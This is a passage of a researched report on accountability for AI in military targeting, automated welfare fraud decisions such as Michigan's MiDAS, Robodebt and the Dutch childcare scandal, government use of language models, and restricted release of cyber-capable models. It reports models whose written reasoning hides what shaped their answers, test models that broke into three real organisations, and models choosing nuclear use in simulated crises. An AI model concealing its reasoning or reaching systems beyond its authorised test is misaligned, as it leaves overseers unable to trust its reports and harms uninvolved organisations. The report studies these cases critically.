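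Military Times quotes Owen Daniels, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who argues that troops need to understand the limits of AI so that they do not simply defer to it. The Pentagon is behind on this kind of work. Government auditors found that 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible AI plan were still incomplete in April 2026. Six of the ten officials the auditors surveyed about individual AI projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use, according to KJZZ.

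### Whether human review works

People who work with automated advice can be too ready to accept it (automation bias) or inclined to reject it just because it comes from a machine (algorithm aversion).

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both distrust of AI and over-reliance on it, known as automation bias, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and received suggestions from a decision aid described as either a human or an AI. The researchers also varied the difficulty of the task and how competent they said the aid was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make some users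 overconfident, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a course.

The participants were ordinary adults, and no lives depended on their decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers evidence closer to the armed forces by comparing cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with a similar sample of the public. The cadets had better calibrated views of AI and were less susceptible to automation bias. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for exhausted officers in the third week of a war. Even a well-trained operator can also do little about another danger the paper warns of, which is that senior leaders may decide to adopt a flawed system.

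Neither experiment tested a modern language model that gives reasons for its advice. Fluent reasons might help a reviewer find an error or make a wrong recommendation more convincing. In early 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested three commercial language models as decision-makers, having them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games. This result is a reason not to assume that a model's military advice will be cautious. It is weak evidence about real decisions, because the models had only the information in the game, no human reviewed their moves, and developers have since released newer models.

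The quality of review matters because it affects how many of a tool's errors get through. Suppose a hypothetical tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of the errors lets 30 through, while a hurried reviewer who catches 20 percent lets 40 through.

The reviewer sees 19 good recommendations for every bad one, which makes it difficult to stay alert. Speed also increases the number of mistaken attacks. If the tool lets the unit handle 2,000 recommendations in the same time, 100 will be wrong, and the hurried reviewer will approve 80 of those. The unit will also hit more genuine targets, which is the reason for using the tool, but it will make 80 mistaken attacks instead of 30.

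A second reviewer who also caught 40 percent would reduce the 30 errors to 18, as long as the two checked independently. If both relied on the same outdated map, the second might catch almost none. Improving the data could reduce errors more than adding reviewers. If better data halved the tool's errors to 25 per 1,000, even the hurried reviewer would let through only 20.

### Venezuela and Iran

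Little is documented about the use of frontier models in combat. According to press reports, the military used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026, but its role has not been made public. Claude could have summarised intelligence, translated documents or helped plan the raid, and these uses would raise quite different questions of responsibility. There is no public evidence that it selected a target or controlled a weapon.

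More is known about the war with Iran. Fortune reported in March that the military used Claude to help identify potential targets, and Bloomberg also reported that the military used Anthropic's tools in Iran operations. If these accounts are correct, Claude supported decisions about whom or what to attack. The reports do not show how many of its suggestions commanders accepted, or how thoroughly anyone checked them.

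The most serious disputed strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab, beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation. Bloomberg's report in June mentioned no finding about the cause or about any use of AI, and Anthropic's chief executive had said he did not know whether the military used the company's tools in the strike. The military's use of AI elsewhere in the war is not evidence that it used AI in this strike. To determine whether it did, investigators would have to find out how the site became a target, how old the information about the building was, and whether any tool had recommended it to the people who approved the attack.

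## Who answers for harm in public services

The law gives a benefit claimant much more protection than it gives a family living beside a military target. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not cut off someone's welfare payments before offering a hearing. The state had to give the recipient notice of its reasons and a chance to answer them before an impartial official, who had to explain the decision. Later cases required less for some other benefits. Many democracies have similar rules.

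### From notice to remedy

Suppose an agency decides that a cleaner with irregular shifts has claimed too much unemployment benefit. She needs five things to hold the agency to account, and an automated system can deprive her of each one.

| Step | What the cleaner needs | How an automated system can fail her |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A message that reaches her in time to respond | The system posts it to an online account she no longer uses |
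| Reasons | Facts she can check against her payslips | The letter gives only a category, such as "income discrepancy" |
| Human review | An official with the time and authority to change the result | The official sees only the system's conclusion, or accepts it out of automation bias |
| Appeal | An independent body that can overturn the decision | She wins, but the system repeats the error with everyone else |
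| Remedy | Her money back, and compensation for other losses | The refund arrives years after she missed the rent |

A failure at one step usually undermines the later ones. If she never sees the letter, the deadline for an appeal passes and the debt becomes final. This affects other people too, because individual complaints often first bring an agency before a forum in Bovens's sense.

Three scandals involving much simpler systems show how this happens. None of them involved a language model.

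### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a program called MiDAS decide many fraud cases. The agency programmed it with logic trees, which are chains of fixed rules. The program found fraud if a claimant did not return a questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers, according to the case summary in Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Claimants then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

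The state auditor found that the agency did not give accused people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). Appeals upheld only 8 percent of the fraud findings. The agency's managers could have treated those reversals as a warning and stopped the program much earlier.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases in which nobody had appealed and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 percent, as Michigan Public (2017) reported. The computer had resolved 40,195 of the cases by itself, and the agency reversed 85 percent of those, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). These figures imply that the agency also reversed over 40 percent of the cases that involved staff. Involving staff seems to have helped, though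 they may simply have handled different kinds of cases. The often quoted 93 percent error rate comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, described in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016), and does not apply to all the cases.

By 2019 Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The refunds averaged about $520. The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. Compensation for other losses took longer because the state denied owing damages until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.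 That came to roughly $6,250 each before legal fees, and most of the people wrongly accused received nothing from the settlement.

Taxpayers and claimants therefore paid. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reported that a federal appeals court sharply criticised the system in 2023 but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury. Claimants also sued two contractors that had key roles in building MiDAS. The company that made MiDAS had said the system worked as the state intended. This is the problem of many hands again, except that here the faulty rule was written down and anyone with access could have read it.

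### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was based on an arithmetical mistake. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often held only a total for the year. The system divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

Suppose the cleaner earned A$13,000 between July and December, lost her job, and correctly reported no income while she received benefits from January to June. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives A$500 a fortnight. The system would count that A$500 as unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. People in her position had to disprove this, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier, and if they could not, the agency demanded repayment.

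The government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

Officials at the Department of Human Services designed the scheme. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, authorised them to develop it in February 2015, and a Cabinet committee approved it a month later. The paper given to the committee did not mention averaging or another department's advice that it was unlawful, according to the Royal Commission findings set out in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

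Several people and bodies could have stopped the scheme. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law, but a senior official had misled the investigation. The same year Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change the system, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other claimants could not use his reasoning. The scheme continued until shortly after September 2019, when the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, found parts of it unlawful.

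The scheme was also meant to save money, but the Royal Commission estimated that it cost A$971 million and saved A$406 million, a net loss of A$565 million. The prime minister read out these figures in *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had taken their own lives after the scheme pursued them for debts.

In 2021 the court approved a A$112 million settlement and found little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then obtained documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and the claimants went back to court. A second settlement, approved in June 2026, adds A$475 million. The government admitted no liability. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gives the proposed fixed payment for most people who had repaid a debt as between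 A$750 and A$1,750. Fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who want an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body, which found in March 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department in 2015 and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. The Royal Commission had found that he failed to ensure Cabinet was properly informed, a criticism he rejects. Neither of the two officials found corrupt will face prosecution, because key admissions they made to investigators are inadmissible in a criminal court. Australia got a fuller explanation than Michigan did, but the way investigators obtained part of it made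 punishment harder.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, people made most of the damaging decisions and software helped choose the targets. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit applications for checking, and non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials who checked a high-scoring application received no explanation of the score, so they could not give the claimant one.

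Because of how the authority read the law, parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. The authority also labelled many parents fraudsters and refused them affordable repayment plans. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) describes the victims as thousands of families, mostly from migrant backgrounds.

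In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow this advice. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts had all failed.

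The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. In a June 2021 press release, Bill Shorten, then an Australian opposition politician, contrasted this with the lack of sanctions for Robodebt. But the resignation had limited effect, since Mark Rutte remained prime minister in the next government. Dutch prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which in effect moved public money from one part of the state to another. The state offered victims at least €30,000 each, and by 2025 it had recognised over 40,000 parents as victims.

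### What a fraud flag means

Even a fairly accurate test flags mostly honest people when fraud is rare. Suppose an agency screens 1,000,000 claimants, 1 percent of whom are committing fraud. The test catches 90 percent of the 10,000 fraudsters, which is 9,000 people. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990,000 honest claimants, or 49,500. Of the 58,500 people flagged, about 15 percent are guilty.

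The share depends heavily on how common fraud is and how often the test wrongly flags honest people. The number of claimants and the 90 percent detection rate stay the same throughout the table.

| Share committing fraud | Honest people wrongly flagged | Guilty people on the list | Honest people on the list | Guilty share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
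| 5% | 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |

The last row may be closest to some real systems. The Royal Commission heard evidence that welfare fraud in Australia was "miniscule", according to its preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

A flag in the first row still raises the probability of fraud from 1 to 15 percent, so an investigator who starts with the flagged files will find far more fraud than one who picks files at random. But treating a flag as proof of fraud, as Michigan did, is a mistake. Human review only partly solves the problem. Caseworkers would have to study all 58,500 files in the first row, and if they cleared 80 percent of the honest people flagged, 9,900 wrong accusations would remain.

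### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures with Smart Check, a model that labelled welfare applications as worth investigating or not. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, the model used 15 data points and an employee checked each label. The city tested for bias, consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, and let reporters study the system afterwards.

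Amsterdam trained the model on the results of past investigations. Early tests showed that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, so the developers gave some training cases more weight, which reduced the difference. When they tried the model on real applications from April to July 2023, it was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and *Trouw*, republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective and abandoned it.

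Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose a model catches 90 percent of fraud and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people in each of two groups. If 1 percent of the first group and 2 percent of the second commit fraud, a flag is right about 15 percent of the time in the first group and 27 percent in the second. To make flags equally reliable for both groups, the developers would generally have to make the error rates unequal. They also cannot be sure of the real fraud rates, because past investigators may have looked harder at one group.

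Amsterdam's pilot showed that a live trial can reveal problems that careful testing misses. One city's model cannot establish that fair screening is impossible, though the pilot is often cited as proof. Amsterdam also ended the pilot within months, whereas the Dutch tax authority and Australia kept using their systems for years despite warnings.

### General-purpose models in public offices

Governments now use language models for a wider range of tasks, few of which are as openly adversarial as fraud detection. Evaluations so far mostly cover office work and advice. Many of them tested models that developers have since replaced, so the error rates they report may be higher than those of current systems.

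The largest British trial gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that participants estimated it saved them 26 minutes a day. The trial had no control group, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken otherwise. The UK's Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation with 1,000 licences and observed some users at work. These users summarised documents faster and better with Copilot, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less well. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

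Summaries of individual cases carry more risk. The UK Home Office tested a tool that summarises asylum interviews. *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) estimated that the tool saved 23 minutes per case. About 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot. In ordinary use, a caseworker would have to notice these faults, probably by rereading the transcript that the summary was meant to replace.

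Some agencies have gone further and asked models to draft decisions. In 2024 Nevada's employment department began work with Google on a system that reads transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and drafts a ruling. The department said a human referee would review every draft. A draft can still influence the referee, who can approve it in minutes but would need hours to write a different ruling.

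People act on the advice of assistants that answer the public's questions, even though these assistants make no decisions themselves. In 2024 the news site The Markup found that New York City's chatbot told employers they could take a share of workers' tips, which is illegal. In January 2026 the UK government announced that it would work with Anthropic on an assistant for its main website, starting with help for jobseekers.

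Citizens often bear the cost of wrong official advice. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a disabled former Navy worker had asked a Navy employee how much he could earn without losing his pension. The employee gave him an outdated rule, so he earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot's advice, unless a legislature provides otherwise.

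### Reasons, versions and suppliers

A language model can supply fluent reasons for a letter that would otherwise give none, but those reasons may differ from what produced its recommendation. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models the same exam questions with and without a hint at an answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models are now old, and exam questions differ from benefit claims, but a claimant could still spend an appeal rebutting a reason that had nothing to do with the result.

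The agency can reduce this risk by having the model cite the document and page behind each factual claim, and by requiring the official to base the decision on those documents. The reasons would then be the official's own, and a tribunal could check them without knowing how the model works.

An appeal may also come months after the decision, when the agency has switched to a newer version of the model. The investigators in Michigan could read the rule about unreturned questionnaires and predict its effect in every case. To reproduce a language model's decision, they would have to run the same version with the same instructions and documents, and even then its answer might vary. An agency that relies on an outside supplier may no longer have access to the old version, for instance if it had to drop Claude in 2026. It therefore needs to keep its own record of the inputs and outputs in each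 case.

Language models also have an advantage over the older systems. A model that could read the cleaner's payslips might have detected that she worked for only half the year, which Robodebt's formula could not do.

### The American rules

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees US federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21 on how civilian agencies use AI. A use counts as "high-impact" under the memorandum if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as a decision on access to government services. The memorandum does not cover national security systems.

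An agency with a high-impact system must test it before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. People harmed by a decision should have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had one year to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, and limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions.

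These duties match most of the steps the cleaner needs, but notice of AI use is an important exception. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum required agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, but M-25-21 has no separate duty to do so. She may therefore have a right to human review without knowing that AI was involved. Other laws still entitle her to notice of the decision itself.

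The phrase "principal basis" is also open to argument. A system can still fall in the category when a human is in charge, but an agency could call a case summary mere background material. If the caseworker reads nothing else, the summary is in practice the principal basis for the decision.

M-25-22 covers purchasing and applies to contracts from solicitations issued after September 2025. It tells agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier, keep control of their data and obtain the right to test and monitor what they buy. An agency that negotiates these terms before signing is more likely to be able to answer an appeal after the supplier changes the model.

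### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, which exempts military uses, classifies systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The authority must monitor the system's operation, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. Before first use, the authority must register the system and assess its effects on fundamental rights. It must tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements.

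Most of this was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses like benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave authorities until August 2030 to make certain older systems comply.

The Act has a gap similar to the American one. A system that only does preparatory work for a decision can fall outside the high-risk category, unless it profiles people. Software that puts the cleaner's documents in date order would probably fall outside it, but software that produces a summary assessing whether she is likely to be hiding income would not, because automatically assessing someone's economic situation is profiling.

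Until the new duties apply, the EU's general data protection law gives some protection by restricting decisions with significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. So an authority can't avoid the rule just by having an official sign off on every score.

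### The cost of delay and unclaimed benefits

Keeping AI out of public services also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of a scandal. The Government Accountability Office found that about 110,000 Americans died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on a disability benefit appeal. Many were already seriously ill, so the delay did not necessarily cause their deaths. Some would have lost their appeals, but those who were entitled to the money never got to use it. If a model could cut the time needed to prepare each file, more people would get a decision while it could still help them.

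Many people never apply for benefits they are entitled to. The US tax authority estimates that about one in five eligible workers do not claim the earned income tax credit, a payment to people on low wages. Policy in Practice, a British company that sells software for finding unclaimed support, estimated in 2024 that people in Great Britain miss out on about £23 billion a year. The company benefits from a high estimate, but official figures for individual benefits also show substantial gaps. An AI assistant that explains the rules at any hour, in a claimant's own language, could reach people who would never get through by telephone.

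Human decisions are not automatically safe either, as the reversed cases in Michigan and the conduct of Dutch officials show. A fair comparison would measure errors, waiting times and successful appeals in similar cases decided with and without the model. The British trials mostly measured how much time staff saved, which is weak evidence of whether claimants got the right decision.

The consequences of an error also depend on what the agency does with the output. If the agency in the screening example used the same kind of test, with the same accuracy, to look for people who are missing out on a benefit, it would write to 58,500 people, of whom 49,500 would not qualify. They would spend an afternoon on a form for nothing and might be disappointed, but none would owe money or face an accusation. The agency would still need enough staff to process the applications, so it could not turn all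 the time saved by automation into budget cuts.

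## Giving capable systems to partners, testers, allies and the public

A benefits agency can cancel a mistaken letter and repay the money, but a developer may find it much harder to undo a decision to let another party use a capable model, especially if that party has its own copy of the weights. The table lists transfers from the easiest to reverse to the hardest. It includes theft because a thief can do the same things with the weights as a recipient the developer chose.

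| Transfer | What the recipient can do | What the developer can withdraw | Who answers for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access, for example for an outside tester | Send requests for an agreed purpose while the developer watches | Access, at once | The tester, under its contract; the developer for what it allowed |
| Restricted release to vetted organisations | Use the model in daily work, often with looser safeguards than the public gets | Access, usually within hours | The organisation and its staff; the developer for its vetting |
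| Access for an ally or agency | Use the model for state purposes, often in secret | Access, if the developer controls the servers | The government concerned, mostly under its own law |
| A copy of the weights | Run and retrain the model | Later versions and support | The holder |
| Open release | The same, for anyone | Nothing that people have already downloaded | Whoever misuses it, if anyone can identify them |
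| Theft | The same, in secret | Nothing | The thief, who is usually out of reach; perhaps the developer, for poor security |

Even in the top rows, a developer that withdraws access cannot take back what the recipient has learned. For example, a partner that used a model to list the flaws in a piece of software still has the list after the developer closes the partner's account. This matters a great deal in cyber defence, where Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up programmes for selected users.

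### One skill for defence and attack

Many software flaws arise because a program doesn't check its input properly. For example, it may reserve space for 32 characters and then copy in input of any length. A model looking for such flaws reads the code, picks out suspicious passages and tries to make the program fail to confirm that the flaw is real. Defenders and attackers both do this work, but a defender must then write a patch, test it and persuade every user to install it, while an attacker needs only one unpatched computer. The patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw.

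Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the cyber skill of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the model's broader ability to understand and modify complex software. If that is right, a developer can't easily remove the dangerous skill through training without losing the useful one. It can filter requests, but a request to find flaws in code looks much the same whoever owns the code, so developers also try to check who is asking.

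### Tests that reached real organisations

Outside testers often get a model before anyone else, and they may need it with few safeguards, because the developer learns little about what a model could do in an attack if the model refuses to take part in the test.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests at outside firms, because of mistakes in the test setup. The tests dated back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

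The developer and the testing firm share responsibility in such a case. The firm has to keep its test separate from the outside world, but the developer supplies a model it knows is good at breaking into systems, and it can insist on inspecting the set-up first. Their contract can divide the costs, but the three organisations had no part in any such contract.

The organisations most urgently needed to be told about the break-ins, because an organisation that doesn't know about a break-in cannot look for anything the intruder left behind or warn its own customers. At least three months passed between the earliest tests and the public disclosure, although Anthropic may have told the organisations privately before then.

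The organisations could find it difficult to get compensation. The main US computer crime law targets intentional access without authorisation, and a firm that believed its test was sealed off can say it did not intend any such access. The organisations could sue for negligence, but US courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, such as the bill for experts to search a network. A testing contract could fill this gap by committing the developer to pay for the clean-up without proof of fault. It could also require the firms to notify anyone affected within 72 hours, the same period as in the GSA clause.

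### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

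The NSA was among the early users, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had excluded Anthropic a month before the launch.

At the end of April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of around 120 (The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026)). Officials reportedly doubted that Anthropic had enough computing capacity. The company replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it described as several weeks of collaboration with the government and others. Public accounts do not explain why officials dropped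 their opposition or whether they got anything in return.

According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic chose partners for whom a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. New partners also had to meet security requirements, which the announcement does not describe. According to hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's technical report on the model, in *Project Glasswing*, monitors check partners' requests for misuse but do not block them. If so, Anthropic relied on choosing trustworthy partners and on catching misuse afterwards.

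### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In the first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

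In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the programme a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He gave no data for this comparison, as a reader pointed out under his post. The best evidence against him comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to Anthropic, the institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. Schneier also complained that Anthropic withheld the details and that almost nobody had patched the flaws. His complaint about secrecy was fair at the time, although publishing the details of unpatched flaws would have helped attackers.

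Outsiders can now check more, partly through a dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. By 2 November, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, including 3,225 that had not gone through that review. It knew of patches for 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight.

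The dashboard also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so readers can later check that Anthropic has not changed the details. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that an early version of this list omitted the only flaw in Anthropic's first report that had an official number. The dashboard now includes it.

The number of patches is the most important figure, because Anthropic meant to give defenders a head start and a flaw stays dangerous until someone fixes it. However, the dashboard cannot show how many users have installed the patches. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Businesses can fix their own code faster. In three weeks, customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy.

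### Access through a supplier

A restricted release is secure only if every partner and contractor keeps its accounts secure. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group still had access when the story appeared, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. A spokesperson said the breach had not affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. Much of the coverage repeated Bloomberg's reporting, including its statement that the group had not used the model for attacks, which outsiders cannot verify. The group reportedly had access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off that access,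 though the group would still know about any flaws it had already found.

The partners had agreed to be vetted and monitored, but the group had not agreed to any conditions. If the group had attacked a hospital, the hospital could have sought compensation from the group and perhaps from the supplier, but it probably would not have known that either was involved. Anthropic might have been able to trace the requests if it had logs and someone told it about the attack.

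### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI launched Daybreak in June 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Daybreak is open to more kinds of applicant than Glasswing and now has two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue provides GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, with safeguards adjusted for security work. Daybreak Red provides specialised models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which handles requests that general models often refuse, according to Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI*.

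Individuals can apply to OpenAI for access by verifying their identity, while organisations apply for managed access. Specialised models require separate approval even after a user passes the identity check, according to jakubfras in *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*. OpenAI permits only authorised defensive work. An identity check can deter misuse because users know OpenAI could identify them, but it doesn't prove that they have permission to test a particular network.

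Security companies can also build the models into products for their own customers, after OpenAI has reviewed the application and helped them test the safeguards. OpenAI widened this part of the programme in August. These products reach many businesses that would never apply themselves, but they add another party between OpenAI and the user, like the integrator in the warehouse example. If a customer misuses the product, the security company is better placed than OpenAI to notice.

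There is less public evidence of results for OpenAI's Daybreak than for Glasswing. Over 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, agreed to join an initiative to fix flaws, according to ITPro. That shows interest in the programme but not how many flaws anyone fixed. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months, giving priority to defenders with few resources (Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). The commitment may cost OpenAI much less than $1 billion, because the company sets the price of its own access.

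### The case for wider access

Critics of restricted release argue that it protects those who are already strong. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's richest companies, and Anthropic acknowledged that power, water and healthcare were not well represented in the first group. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had admitted about 200. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, a security firm, said in SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* that everyone else was "still outside the club".

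OpenAI has made a similar argument, writing on its blog that it did not think it right to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", as CyberScoop reported. But OpenAI does decide who can use its specialised models, so it differs from Anthropic mainly in how many people it admits.

A small hospital is more likely to lack somebody who can judge the findings and fix the software than to lack the money to run the model. Anthropic charged $25 for a million tokens, or word fragments, of input. At roughly ten tokens a line, a model could read a million lines of code once for about $250, though a thorough search takes many passes and the output costs more.

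Defenders of restricted access can reply that a small hospital runs mostly software that other companies wrote. If those companies use the model to find and fix flaws, the hospital benefits without using it. This is a good argument for giving large suppliers early access. It works less well for old equipment whose maker has gone out of business, or for programs the hospital wrote itself, and it assumes the hospital installs updates.

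The objection about power is harder to answer, because a company that chooses who may use the best cyber model can favour its investors and customers, and rejected applicants have no independent body to appeal to. *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that exclusive access is one of the routes to power. Published criteria and a right to an outside review of refusals would help without opening the model to everyone. An end date for the restriction would also help, since attackers will eventually get comparable models. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months.

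### Allied governments and the June cut-off

Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that the June expansion reached organisations in countries friendly to the United States, such as Australia, France, India and Japan. The newspaper also named NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the new partners. ENISA's position is unclear, because a month later a European Commission spokesperson said the EU was still seeking access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime.

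About a week after the expansion, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is built on the same model as Mythos 5, a newer restricted model, but has extra safeguards against uses like cyber attacks. On 2 June, Anthropic had written that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for such a release, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

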